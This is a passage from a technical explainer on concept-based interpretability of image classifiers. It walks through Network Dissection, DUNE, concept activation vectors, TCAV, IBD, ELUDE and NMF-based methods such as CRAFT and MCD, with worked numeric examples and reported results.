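A cut-off of 0.04 is low. If the channel's region and the concept's mask have the same total area, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8% of each overlaps with the other. The cut-off is low partly because the threshold keeps the channel's region small. If a concept covers 10% of the image area and the channel's region covers 0.5%, the IoU is only $0.5 / 10 = 0.05$ even when the region lies entirely inside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That supports using the count to compare networks,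 but it gives less reason to trust the name of any single channel that barely passes.

A channel whose best match scores below the cut-off gets no name. A user can build an explanation by grouping channels that share a name and adding up their relevance. As Chormai and colleagues point out, matching neurons to concepts divides the activation space into subspaces, one for each concept. The relevance of the unnamed channels goes into a residual, which is not guaranteed to be small.

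Bau and colleagues also had human raters check the names, using AlexNet, an older image classifier that they had trained to recognise scenes. The raters saw the 15 image regions that most activated a channel and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For the channels that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's names and 91% of the names that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Network Dissection can only assign names from the Broden dataset, which has few words for the simple patterns that early layers detect.

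Another weakness is that the names depend only on the strongest 0.5% of activations. The VGG16 channel that activates most on cars but matters a lot for alligators could therefore get the name "car". Relevance Maximization would be a useful check before anyone gives a component such a name.

The same study contains the best argument for using neurons, which is that they are easier to interpret than random directions in activation space. If concepts appeared in most directions, the two would be equally easy to interpret. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer by applying a random rotation, which replaced each channel with a mixture of all of them. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Undoing the rotation before the next layer leaves the network's predictions unchanged,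 so the drop came entirely from the change of axes.

The experiment shows that this network's neurons are much better axes than random ones. A random rotation is a weak baseline, though, and a carefully chosen set of directions could match more concepts than the neurons do.

### When one neuron has several meanings

The main objection to treating neurons as concepts is that many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The VGG16 channel that responds to both cars and coarse patterns is an example. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) mentions a common explanation called superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than a layer has neurons, so some concepts have to share neurons.

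A polysemantic neuron can merge separate reasons for a prediction into one CRP component, although the component's heatmap still shows the relevance that passed through the channel and the total is still correct. On a photograph of a car parked on rough cobblestones, for example, a channel might respond to both the car and the cobblestones, and its component would combine the two in one number. The split was meant to remove this defect, which the ordinary heatmap also has.

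One approach is to split a neuron's responses into groups. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) collects the inputs that strongly activate a neuron, clusters them, and finds a direction in activation space for each cluster. The user can decide how finely to separate the concepts. Each direction combines many neurons, so the method starts from a single neuron but does not treat individual neurons as the right axes.

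Bağcı and colleagues describe two later methods that try to keep the neuron and divide its inputs. PURE, which Dreyer and colleagues published in 2024, clusters the contributions a neuron receives from earlier neurons, on the assumption that a neuron that responds to both dogs and violins gets the two signals from different places. PURE does not change the network, so users have no separate "dog" unit to inspect or switch off. Hesse and colleagues created such units in 2025 by rewriting the weights of convolutional channels, but their method required labels and left a residual neuron with no clear meaning.

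### Dividing a neuron's weights with DUNE

DUNE, short for "disentangling units with no error", creates separate units without labels. It takes the image patches that activate a neuron $u$ most strongly and, for each patch, computes the contribution of every neuron $j$ in the previous layer, which is the weight times the activation, $W_{uj} q_j$. LRP uses the same product to divide relevance. DUNE scales each patch's list of contributions to unit norm, so that only the pattern matters, and then clusters the lists with HDBSCAN, which infers the number of clusters from the data and leaves out ambiguous cases. If HDBSCAN finds only one cluster, DUNE doesn't split the neuron.

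Each cluster becomes a subunit with its own incoming weights. If neuron $j$ contributes clearly more to one cluster than to the rest, that subunit gets the whole weight $W_{uj}$. If a few clusters clearly lead, their subunits share the weight equally, and if none do, all the subunits share it. DUNE chooses how large the lead must be separately for each neuron, by testing which value makes the subunits respond most selectively to their own clusters. The weights of the subunits always add up to the original weight, and so do their biases. For every input, therefore,

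$$\sum_c a_u^{(c)} = a_u$$

where $a_u$ is the neuron's value before any nonlinearity. The rest of the network receives this sum and behaves as before.

Suppose a neuron has the weights $(2, 3, 1)$ and no bias. Its first input is active for dogs, the second for violins, and the third for both. DUNE would split the neuron into a dog subunit with weights $(2, 0, 0.5)$ and a violin subunit with weights $(0, 3, 0.5)$. A dog patch with inputs $(4, 0, 2)$ gives the neuron a value of 10, with 9 from the dog subunit and 1 from the violin subunit. A violin patch with inputs $(0, 3, 2)$ gives it a value of 11, with 1 from the dog subunit and 10 from the violin subunit.

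Relevance splits the same way. The network uses only the sum of the subunits, so they all have the same gradient, and gradient times activation divides the neuron's score in proportion to their values. If the neuron has a relevance of 5 on the dog patch, the dog subunit gets 4.5 and the violin subunit gets 0.5.

As with the virtual layer, exactness doesn't show whether the split is good, since any division of the weights would preserve the sum. Bağcı and colleagues therefore compared DUNE with a random division and with other methods on the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, an image network trained without labels. Most of the other methods were sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rebuild activations from a large set of learned features. Most methods produced up to eight times as many units as the layer has neurons.

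The C-Score measures how similar a unit's 100 most activating images are to each other, according to the original network's own representation. SIM@1 picks the single concept that best describes a unit and measures how well the presence of that concept predicts the unit's activation on new images. Because SIM@1 covers all the test images, it also penalises units whose strongest activations have a clear meaning but which respond more weakly to unrelated things. Higher scores are better on both measures.

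| Units | C-Score | SIM@1 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Semi-NMF (a matrix factorisation) | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.3% |

DUNE kept the accuracy of the original network and had the best scores on both measures, although its lead on SIM@1 was small. The random division scored only 35.7 and 13.4, so the gain came from the clusters and not from having more units. Three vision-language models judged which of two units had the more coherent top images. They picked Semi-NMF in 78% of its comparisons and DUNE in 67%. A user who cares only about clear example images might therefore choose Semi-NMF, although it lowers accuracy by six percentage points.

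The results vary between networks. On ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network, DUNE raised the C-Score from 9.9 to 32.7 but barely raised SIM@1, from 18.2 for the original neurons to 18.5. The Matching Pursuit SAE reached 33.0 on SIM@1. On two small language models, DUNE again preserved the activations exactly, but its interpretability scores were mixed.

Results also depend on the choice of measure. Bağcı and colleagues clustered the raw activations of DINOv2 and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. This raised the C-Score to 80.1, well above DUNE's, but SIM@1 fell to 25.7. They had expected the high C-Score, because it is calculated from the same representation that the cluster centres came from.

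Bağcı and colleagues used image captions to test whether the subunits are useful for intervening in a model. They asked the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision whether an image contained, say, a cake, and found the units that contributed most to the answer "yes". They then suppressed those units, had the model describe the image, and checked whether the cake had disappeared from the caption while the other objects remained. They repeated this for 2,955 pairs of images and concepts. At settings that removed the target from 53–55% of the captions, DUNE preserved 67% of the other concepts, compared with 60% for the Matching Pursuit SAE and 41% for the original neurons. This is stronger evidence than similar-looking example images, because it shows that changing a subunit affects its concept more selectively than changing the whole neuron. The separation is still far from complete, since a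 third of the other concepts also disappeared.

DUNE's slowest step happens before anyone uses the network. Splitting one layer of DINOv2 took 26 to 30 hours on a single graphics processor with unoptimised code. Afterwards, the network took 436 milliseconds to process a batch of 256 images, up from 374. The current version works only on linear layers and 1 × 1 convolutions, so it can't split attention heads or the 3 × 3 convolutions of VGG16.

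DUNE also treats each neuron separately, so it can split a neuron that responds to several concepts but can't combine the parts of a concept that several neurons share. Subunits of different neurons may therefore respond to the same thing. For example, the two dot channels of the Northern Flicker would remain two components. Bağcı and colleagues suggest using correlations between subunits to remove such duplicates, but then the subunits would no longer add up exactly to the original neurons.

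## Learning components from labelled concepts

A direction in activation space gives each neuron in the layer its own positive or negative weight, so it can combine neurons that share a concept. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples of a concept can find such a direction, and the resulting component is already named by the concept's label.

### From examples to a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* calls the direction a concept activation vector (CAV). To get one for "striped", an analyst follows four steps:

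1. Collect images of striped things and a second set of images without the concept, usually random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. It computes $v^\top a + \beta$ and answers "striped" if the result is positive.
4. Keep the weight vector $v$, scaled to length one. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped examples.

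The images don't have to come from the network's training data. Some of the original experiments used only 30 images from a search engine.

The weight vector detects the concept well, but it doesn't always show how the concept changes the activations. Suppose neuron 1 responds to stripes and brightness, while neuron 2 responds only to brightness. The best classifier subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 to cancel the brightness, so its weights are proportional to $(1, -1)$. But adding stripes to an image changes only neuron 1, so the activations move along $(1, 0)$.

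The analyst can estimate this other direction by subtracting the average activation of the rest of the images from that of the striped images, provided that both sets are equally bright overall. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called a Pattern-CAV, which predicts the activations from the label rather than the reverse. For a yes-or-no label, this gives the same direction as the difference between the two averages.

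Both kinds of direction depend on the examples. If all the striped examples are zebras and the counterexamples are random photographs, the direction may also respond to grass, legs and manes. Photographs of horses would be better counterexamples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* similarly uses dotted and meshed textures as the negative set for learning "striped". The resulting direction means "striped rather than dotted or meshed", which is narrower than "striped rather than anything else".

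Sorting new images by how well they match a direction is one way to check it. When the same study sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, and when it sorted neckties by a "model women" direction, the top three all showed women. A direction's label can therefore be narrower or broader than what the direction detects.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that the direction also depends on which random images the analyst draws and on random steps in training the classifier. Using the difference of averages instead of a classifier removes the randomness in training but not in sampling. Drawing four times as many random images roughly halves the sampling error in their average, but it doesn't correct a bias in the concept images, such as a "striped" set that contains only zebras.

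### Why TCAV doesn't divide the score

The best-known use of these directions is TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". It asks how the score of a class would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the concept:

$$S(x) = \nabla_a f(x)^\top v$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras would mean moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score on 90% of zebra images.

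Random sets of images also produce a direction, so a single TCAV score is weak evidence. The method repeats the training with different random counterexamples, typically 500 times, and tests whether the scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used classifiers, the results supported some obvious guesses, such as red being important for fire engines and huskies for dogsleds.

$S(x)$ is a sensitivity, not a contribution, because it leaves out how strongly the concept is present. In the earlier two-neuron example, the context vector for gradient times input is the gradient, $c = (2, -1)$. If the concept is neuron 1, the sensitivity is 2 whatever the neuron's activation, but the neuron contributes 6 to the score when its activation is 3 and nothing when its activation is 0. TCAV can therefore count stripes as important for an image that has none, because adding some would raise the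 score.

The final step also counts only signs, so it discards the size of the effect. If ten concepts each had a TCAV score of 1, the scores wouldn't show how to divide a logit among them. In the layer just before a linear output, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score of a given direction can only be 0 or 1.

TCAV is still useful for checking a suspicion about a whole class. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* trained models on pictures of objects such as cabs and cucumbers, with a caption at the bottom of each image. Varying how often the captions were wrong produced some models that relied on the caption and others that relied on the picture. TCAV scores closely tracked which one a model used. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reports that in a 50-person study of two of these models, only 52% of participants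 could tell which source a model relied on from saliency maps, which are heatmaps of pixel importance.

### Splitting the class weights with IBD

Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) uses the same kind of direction to divide the score. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) applies it to the last layer of an image classifier, where the score of a class is a linear function $w^\top a + b$. Here $w$ is the weight vector of the class, and $a$ is the final convolutional layer's activation vector averaged over all positions. Since the score is linear, $w$ is also the context vector.

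Zhou and colleagues first build a dictionary of concept directions from Broden, the labelled image collection used in Network Dissection. They keep the objects and parts that have at least ten images each, which leaves 660 concepts. For each concept, they train a classifier on the activation vectors of single positions, with pixel masks as labels and 20 negative examples for every positive one. In five further rounds, they select especially difficult negatives. They then subtract the average of all the classifiers' weight vectors from each weight vector and scale the result to length one, which gives the concept vectors $q_i$.

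The next step writes the class weights as a sum of a few concept vectors and a residual $r$:

$$w = s_1 q_1 + \dots + s_n q_n + r$$

IBD chooses concepts greedily. It tries every concept in the dictionary, finds the coefficients that bring the sum closest to $w$, and keeps the concept that leaves the shortest residual. It then looks for the best concept to add to those already chosen, refitting all the coefficients each time. The coefficients must be positive because Zhou and colleagues think a negated concept is harder to understand.

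Multiplying both sides by the activations of an image splits its score:

$$w^\top a + b = \sum_i s_i\, q_i^\top a + r^\top a + b$$

The term $s_i q_i^\top a$ is the contribution of concept $i$. It can be negative even though $s_i$ is positive, because $q_i^\top a$ can be negative for some images. Computing $s_i q_i^\top A_p$ from the activation vector $A_p$ at each position $p$ gives a heatmap for the concept. The heatmap's average is the concept's contribution, because $a$ is the average of $A_p$ over positions. The concept heatmaps and the residual heatmap add up to the usual class activation map, $w^\top A_p$.

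This works directly only if the network averages over positions and then applies one linear layer. For other networks, Zhou and colleagues replace $w$ with the gradient at the final convolutional layer, averaged over positions. The gradient depends on the image, so each image needs its own search for concepts.

For one photograph that a network classified as "living room", the wall contributed 24.8% of the score, the sofa 9.3% and the table 6.25%. For a "topiary garden", "hedge" contributed the most, at 21.0%, but "tail" contributed 6.6% and "sheep" 4.5%. The animal concepts make sense as evidence for a garden only if its hedges are cut into animal shapes, which a user can check with the heatmaps.

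Some explanations included more doubtful reasons. VGG16 correctly recognised a crosswalk and a market, but the concept "airplane" contributed to the first prediction and "sofa" to the second. For a photograph of playing cards on a table in a recreation room, ResNet18 predicted an art school, with contributions from "hand", "paper" and "drawing", while VGG16 predicted a cafeteria, with contributions from "table", "chair" and "map".

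Zhou and colleagues also asked online raters to compare explanations of the same prediction. On average, the raters found IBD's explanations more reasonable than single heatmaps or explanations based on individual neurons labelled by Network Dissection. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because raters can only judge whether the reasons sound right for the scene, and a faithful explanation of a bad model should sound unreasonable.

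### How much a fixed vocabulary leaves out

The residual made up 40.2% of the living room score and 46.0% of the topiary garden score, both lower than average. For scene classification with ResNet50, the 660 concepts left a mean residual of 65.9%, so most of what drove the predictions fell outside the labelled concepts.

A larger dictionary would probably reduce the residual, but labels are expensive. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, note that labelling every pixel is especially expensive and that a dataset for one domain may be little use in another. Some newer methods pair components with names in ordinary language, as in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026). Zhou and colleagues warn that the residual might never reach zero, because a network may use visual features that match no human concept. IBD also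 bans negative coefficients, so if a bed is evidence against "workplace", no bed component can express this and the effect goes into the residual.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, allow negative weights and try to describe the part that the labels miss. ELUDE approximates the model's predictions in two stages:

$$\text{class scores} \approx W_A^\top A(x) + W_f^\top f(x)$$

$A(x)$ is a list of zeros and ones that records which labelled attributes appear in the image, and $f(x)$ is the network's activation vector in its second-to-last layer. ELUDE first learns $W_A$ alone, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. It then keeps $W_A$ fixed and learns $W_f$, which may use only a small number $r$ of directions in activation space. The order matters because the network's last layer predicts its outputs perfectly from $f(x)$. If ELUDE learned both parts together, it could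 fit the outputs without using the labels.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this on a ResNet18 scene classifier with 112 labelled objects and parts. They measured how often the explanation picked the same class as the model. They also trained a linear layer on all the activations for the same images to find the best result they could expect.

| Model's task | Labels alone | All activations |
|---|---|---|
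| Indoor or outdoor | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| 16 types of scene | 46.2% | 78.0% |

Six attributes were enough for the indoor–outdoor task. Sky, tree and building indicated an outdoor scene, and floor, wall and ceiling indicated an indoor one. With 16 types of scene, the labels recovered an average of 46.2% of the model's predictions, but this varied widely by type. They recovered 99.0% of its "home/hotel" predictions and 93.5% of those for commercial buildings and towns, but none for seven other types.

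A few unlabelled directions closed most of the gap. Four raised agreement to over 70%, and eight raised it to over 75%. Some were easy to interpret. For example, images at one end of one direction showed castle-like buildings, and images at one end of another showed people eating. An analyst could label such images and add the new concept to the vocabulary. With all 365 scene classes, however, ELUDE needed 32 directions to exceed 65% agreement and 64 to exceed 70%.

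ELUDE's first stage predicts the model's answer from the image's true labels and uses nothing from inside the model, a drawback that IBD avoids. If floors appear in nearly all indoor photographs, "floor" will predict the answer "indoor" even for a network that doesn't use floors. Learning the labelled part first also attributes to the labels any information they share with the activations. ELUDE therefore shows how well a vocabulary can predict the model's answers, but its weights don't divide the model's actual score.

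Ramaswamy and colleagues applied the same test to a concept bottleneck model, which makes its predictions through a layer of named concepts. The model was trained on 200 classes of birds. The true labels for 112 attributes predicted the model's output only 29.4% of the time, barely more than the 26.6% for a standard ResNet18. The bottleneck's neurons apparently encoded more than the attributes they were named after.

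The percentages for IBD and ELUDE aren't comparable, since IBD's measures a share of the score and ELUDE's measures agreement on the predicted class. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote IBD's 65.9% for comparison as the part that IBD explains, but Zhou and colleagues report it as the part left unexplained.

Yeh and colleagues describe a more general check, the completeness score. It asks how accurately the best possible classifier could do the task if it saw only the concept scores:

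$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from concept scores} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

If the model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and predictions from the concept scores are right 70% of the time, completeness is 0.5. One missing concept can reduce completeness to zero. In Yeh and colleagues' example, the model's output depends on whether an odd number of independent features is present. If the vocabulary lacks one of those features, predictions from the others are no better than guessing.

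A high score doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, because enough random directions would also preserve all the information in a layer. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove a related guarantee for methods that rebuild the activations from concepts. If the rest of the network is linear, the average error in the score is at most a constant times the average error in the rebuilt activations. A small activation error therefore has little effect on the score unless the constant is large. The effect of a large activation error depends on whether the model responds to what is missing.

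### When concept directions overlap

Even if the vocabulary covered everything, the components could be ambiguous. Directions from separate classifiers are rarely perpendicular, and the formula $R_k = (u_k^\top a)(u_k^\top c)$ for a unit-length direction $u_k$ conserves the total only if they are. In the earlier example, the activations are $a = (3, 1)$ and the context vector is $c = (2, -1)$, with a total relevance of 5. If the concepts are $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = (1, 1)$, which are 45 degrees apart, the formula gives 6 and 2 after $u_2$ is scaled to length one. The sum is 8 because the formula double-counts the part that the directions share.

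There are two ways to restore the total. The first measures each concept's strength in the activations with a dot product, as a classifier would, which gives $u_1^\top a = 3$ and $u_2^\top a = 4$. It then expresses the response as a combination of the directions, $c = 3u_1 - 1u_2$. Multiplying the strengths by these coefficients gives scores of $3 \times 3 = 9$ and $4 \times (-1) = -4$. Any part of the activations outside the concepts' span goes into a residual. Chormai and colleagues use this rule to fit IBD's concept vectors into their virtual layer for a benchmark.

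The second way is to write the activations as a combination of the directions, $a = 2u_1 + 1u_2$, and take the dot product of each direction with the response, $u_1^\top c = 2$ and $u_2^\top c = 1$. The scores are now $2 \times 2 = 4$ and $1 \times 1 = 1$. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) splits activations this way, with a subspace for each concept and another for everything the concepts leave out.

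IBD's own procedure gives a third answer. It can't use the coefficient −1, so it keeps only $u_1$, with a coefficient of 2, and leaves the residual $(0, -1)$.

| Rule | Score of $u_1$ | Score of $u_2$ | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the activations | 9 | −4 | 0 | 5 |
| Solving the activations for coefficients | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| IBD with positive coefficients | 6 | not used | −1 | 5 |

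The model, image and concepts are the same in every row, yet $u_2$ is either evidence against the class, evidence for it, or absent from the explanation. The choice between the first two rules should depend on where the directions came from. A classifier's weight vector is meant to be multiplied with activations, so the dot-product rule fits it. A difference of averages describes what a concept adds to the activations, so solving for coefficients makes more sense.

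Neither rule is reliable when two directions are almost parallel. If $u_2$ were $(10, 1)$, less than six degrees from $u_1$, the dot-product rule would give 36 and −31, and solving for coefficients would give −14 and 19. Both pairs still add up to 5, but neither is a good measure of how much each concept mattered.

Directions often overlap because concepts occur together in the data. Suppose a network represents neckties by $(1, 0)$ and beards by $(0, 1)$, and beards appear in 80% of the images with a necktie and 20% of those without. Subtracting the average activation of the images without neckties from that of the images with them then gives $(1, 0.6)$ as the direction for neckties, because the necktie images also contain more beards. If neckties likewise appear in 80% of the images with a beard and 20% of those without, the direction for beards is $(0.6, 1)$. The two learned directions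 have a cosine similarity of 0.88 (it is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones), although the network represents the concepts by perpendicular directions. A classifier trained to detect beards could avoid this in clean data, but when beards are hard to detect, it will also rely on neckties.

Some overlap may also come from the network itself. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* describes it as natural for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, to have similar directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues give the example that if the detectors for "car" and "red" point in similar directions, a network's representation of a car can also count as red, whatever the car's colour.

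### Making the directions perpendicular

Erogullari and colleagues learn all the directions together and penalise overlap. They put the directions in the rows of a matrix $C$ and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\, \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

The first term rewards directions that fit the labels. When the rows of $C$ have length one, $CC^\top$ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of rows, so the second term sums the squared similarities over all pairs of different concepts. For the necktie and beard directions above, it is $2 \times 0.88^2 \approx 1.55$. The closest perpendicular pair is $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are the directions that the network in the example uses.

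Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on VGG16 and ResNet18 with two datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with labels for 40 attributes, such as "mustache" and "wearing necktie". FunnyBirds contains computer-generated birds, which let them control the correlation between body parts. They paired a given type of beak with a particular type of tail 70% of the time. After 300 rounds of training that started from ordinary Pattern-CAVs, the directions were almost or completely perpendicular in all four combinations of network and dataset.

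They also checked how well each direction still detected its concept, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it. In most experiments, the average AUROC rose at first, then fell and settled slightly below its starting value. The change varied by concept. With VGG16 on CelebA, "pale skin" improved the most, "young" lost the most, and "black hair" barely changed. A user who cares about one concept should therefore check the AUROC for that concept rather than the average.

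The results also depend on the penalty's weight $\alpha$. Erogullari and colleagues tried values from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, this time starting from random directions. Between about $10^{-4}$ and 1, the directions became perpendicular and the average AUROC was higher than without the penalty. At much larger values, AUROC dropped sharply because the penalty outweighed the fit to the labels. A variant gives selected pairs of concepts extra weight, so the penalty acts mainly on those that overlap.

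The new directions were better at changing one concept at a time. Erogullari and colleagues used an image-generating model to add a necktie to photographs of faces. The ordinary direction also added features such as a mustache or glasses, while the perpendicular direction added the necktie with much less effect on other features.

In a more controlled test, they stamped a date on 40% of the "blond" training images and 0.5% of the others, so that VGG16 would learn to treat the stamp as evidence of blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the stamped images and a tenth of the unstamped ones, which made the two concepts overlap. Removing the ordinary stamp direction from the activations helped only slightly on stamped test images and significantly reduced accuracy on clean ones. When they removed the perpendicular direction instead, the model did well on both.

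These experiments show that the directions isolate concepts better, but they don't measure how well the directions divide a class score. Erogullari and colleagues' heatmaps start from the dot product of the activations and the concept direction, so they show where the network detects a necktie, not how much the necktie contributed to "blond". Calculating that contribution requires including the context vector. This is easier with perpendicular directions, because the dot-product rule and the coefficient rule then give the same result.

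Perpendicular directions aren't always the right ones, though. If the network uses some of the same features for beards and mustaches, making their directions perpendicular divides those features in a way that the model doesn't. Requiring perpendicular directions also limits the number of concepts. Erogullari and colleagues had about 40 concepts and far more neurons, but the last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels, so it can have at most 512 perpendicular directions, too few for the 660 concepts in IBD's dictionary.

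## Finding components without labels by reconstructing activations

An analyst without concept labels can still look for patterns that recur in the activations. Most methods treat this as compression, searching for a few directions that can reconstruct thousands of activation vectors. They assume that a pattern the network reuses across many images is probably a concept.

Put the activation vectors of $n$ image patches in the rows of a matrix $A$, with one column per neuron. The methods approximate it as

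$$A \approx ZV$$

where the $r$ rows of $V$ are the directions and $Z$ records how strongly each direction is present in each patch. With 10,000 patches, 512 neurons and 25 directions, $Z$ and $V$ together contain about 263,000 numbers, compared with 5.1 million in $A$.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) showed that the existing extraction methods all fit this template, known as dictionary learning. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), most unsupervised methods differ only in their constraints on $Z$ and $V$. The clustering method that Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019 assigns each patch exactly one direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) lets each patch use every direction but requires the directions to be perpendicular.

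### Building activations from parts

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of $Z$ and $V$ to be zero or positive. This suits layers that end in ReLU, whose activations are never negative. Here is an example with three patches, three neurons and two directions:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&4&0\\0&2&2\\1&3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

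The first patch contains only the direction $(1, 2, 0)$, at strength 2. The second contains only $(0, 1, 1)$, at strength 2, and the third contains both at strength 1. Because the directions and strengths have no negative values, the directions can only add to each other, so each one tends to represent a part of the pattern rather than a correction to another part.

Real activations rarely factor exactly, so a program minimises the squared difference between $A$ and $ZV$. It usually alternates between two steps, solving for the strengths with the directions fixed, then for the directions with the strengths fixed. Each step is easy to solve, but the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

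*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) compared several factorisations in a framework called ICE. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) best preserved the model's predictions and produced the concepts that made the most sense to people.

ICE explains one class at a time, using the last convolutional layer. In the networks it covers, the class score is linear in the average activation vector, so it is simple to divide among the concepts. Suppose an image consists of the three patches above and the class weights are $(1, 1, -2)$. Each direction has an average strength of 1, and the dot products of the two directions with the class weights are 3 and −1, so the concepts contribute 3 and −1 to the logit. These add up to 2, which is the whole logit apart from the bias. Although NMF doesn't allow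 negative numbers in its factors, the class weights can be negative, so a concept can still be evidence against a class.

At other layers, the context vector $c$ takes the place of the class weights. If an activation vector $a$ has strengths $z_i$ for the directions $v_i$ and the rebuilt vector is $\hat a$, then

$$a^\top c = \sum_i z_i\,(v_i^\top c) + (a - \hat a)^\top c$$

This is the coefficient rule for overlapping directions, with the reconstruction error as the residual. ICE's contributions add up to the score for the reconstructed activations, which differs from the real score by the residual term.

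### Breaking a concept down and ranking it

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard et al., 2023) applies NMF to the activations of image crops. It collects the images that a network assigns to a class, cuts them into crops, and records one averaged activation vector per crop. It includes misclassified images because correctly classified ones alone could hide a bias. For example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT's two most influential concepts for this prediction were "dirt" and "ski pants", which suggests that the network had learned to associate shovels with people clearing snow.

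CRAFT also tries to split concepts that are too broad. Late layers tend to merge different features of the same class, so one direction may cover several of them. Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops in which the direction is strongest and run NMF again on their activations at an earlier layer. People in their experiments generally found the resulting sub-concepts more coherent than the original. However, the second factorisation describes everything those crops have in common, whether or not it contributed to the original concept. CRP's masks in two layers are a better way to check whether it did.

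To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies each one's strength by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the network. The total Sobol index is the share of the variation in the output $Y$ that would remain, on average, if every other concept were held fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_j \text{ for all } j \neq i)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

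In the ICE example, $Y = 3M_1 - M_2$. The variance is proportional to $3^2 + 1^2$, so the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If the output were $M_1 M_2$ instead, both indices would be $4/7$ and would add up to more than 1, because each includes the interaction between $M_1$ and $M_2$.

The Sobol index is useful for ranking concepts. In tests on over 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices reduced the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. But the index can't divide a prediction into components, because it loses the sign of each contribution and the indices needn't sum to any particular total.

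CRAFT makes its heatmaps by tracing a concept's strength back to the pixels, which requires differentiating through the NMF solution. The heatmaps show what made the network detect "dirt" but not how much "dirt" added to the "shovel" score. To find that contribution, the user would have to multiply by $v_i^\top c$.

### Giving a concept several directions

A single direction may be too narrow for a concept such as fur, which varies in colour and texture. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* represents each concept as a subspace instead. The preferred version first writes each activation vector as a combination of as few other activation vectors as possible. These tend to come from the same subspace as the original vector, so the method clusters vectors that appear in each other's combinations. It then runs PCA on each cluster to find the directions that span it.

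The method puts everything perpendicular to all the concepts into an additional subspace, the orthogonal complement. Every activation vector then splits into one piece $a_k$ per subspace, including the complement, with no reconstruction error. At the last hidden layer, multiplying each piece by the class weights $w$ gives scores that add up to the logit without its bias.

To choose how many concepts to use, MCD measures how much of the class weights they cover:

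$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w_\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

Here $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ in the complement. If $w = (3, 4)$ and the concepts cover only the first neuron, $\eta$ is $1 - 16/25 = 0.36$. On an image that doesn't activate the second neuron, those concepts still explain the entire score, so $\eta$ describes the class and can't replace the residual for a particular image.

With $\eta$ set to 0.5, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts for ten ImageNet classes in a ResNet50, compared with 146.7 for PCA. The explanation is much shorter, but each concept is a subspace with 44.2 dimensions on average, or about 212 in total, so MCD used more directions than PCA. For a police van, the five concepts appeared to represent windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. Only the complement, which was mostly background, was evidence against the class.

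Making the subspaces perpendicular worked badly because one broad concept then dominated the explanation. In a photograph of a golden retriever, the method no longer separated the head from the fur. The parts of a dog usually appear together, so their activations overlap, and the perpendicular constraint seems to put most of that overlap in the first subspace.

### Matching the model's predictions

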